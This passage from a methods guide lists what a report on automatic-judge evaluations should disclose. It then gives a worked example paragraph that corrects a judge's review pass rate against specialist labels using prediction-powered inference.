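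- The counts of agreement and disagreement between judge and experts, separately for each system.
- The uncorrected result, the corrected result and the name of the correction.
- A 95% interval, and whether it covers the uncertainty from the labelled texts as well as from the texts that only the judge scored.
- Whether the developers trained or tuned the system on this judge's scores.

For the company's reviews, the report could fit in a paragraph:

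> We estimated the share of reviews that a specialist would pass. The automatic judge (version and prompt in the supplement) passed 1,600 of 2,000 reviews. Specialists who had not seen its verdicts labelled another 200, drawn at random from the same month's requests. The judge and the specialist both passed 130 of these, only the judge passed 30, only the specialist passed 10, and neither passed 30. A second specialist read 50 of the 200 and agreed with the first on 41. We used the specialists' labels to correct the judge's pass rate by prediction-powered inference, which gave 70% (95% interval 64–76%). We fixed the prompt before drawing the sample and did not train the system on the judge's scores.

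A reader can use the four counts to recalculate the estimate with either correction and to see that the judge passed half of the reviews that specialists rejected.
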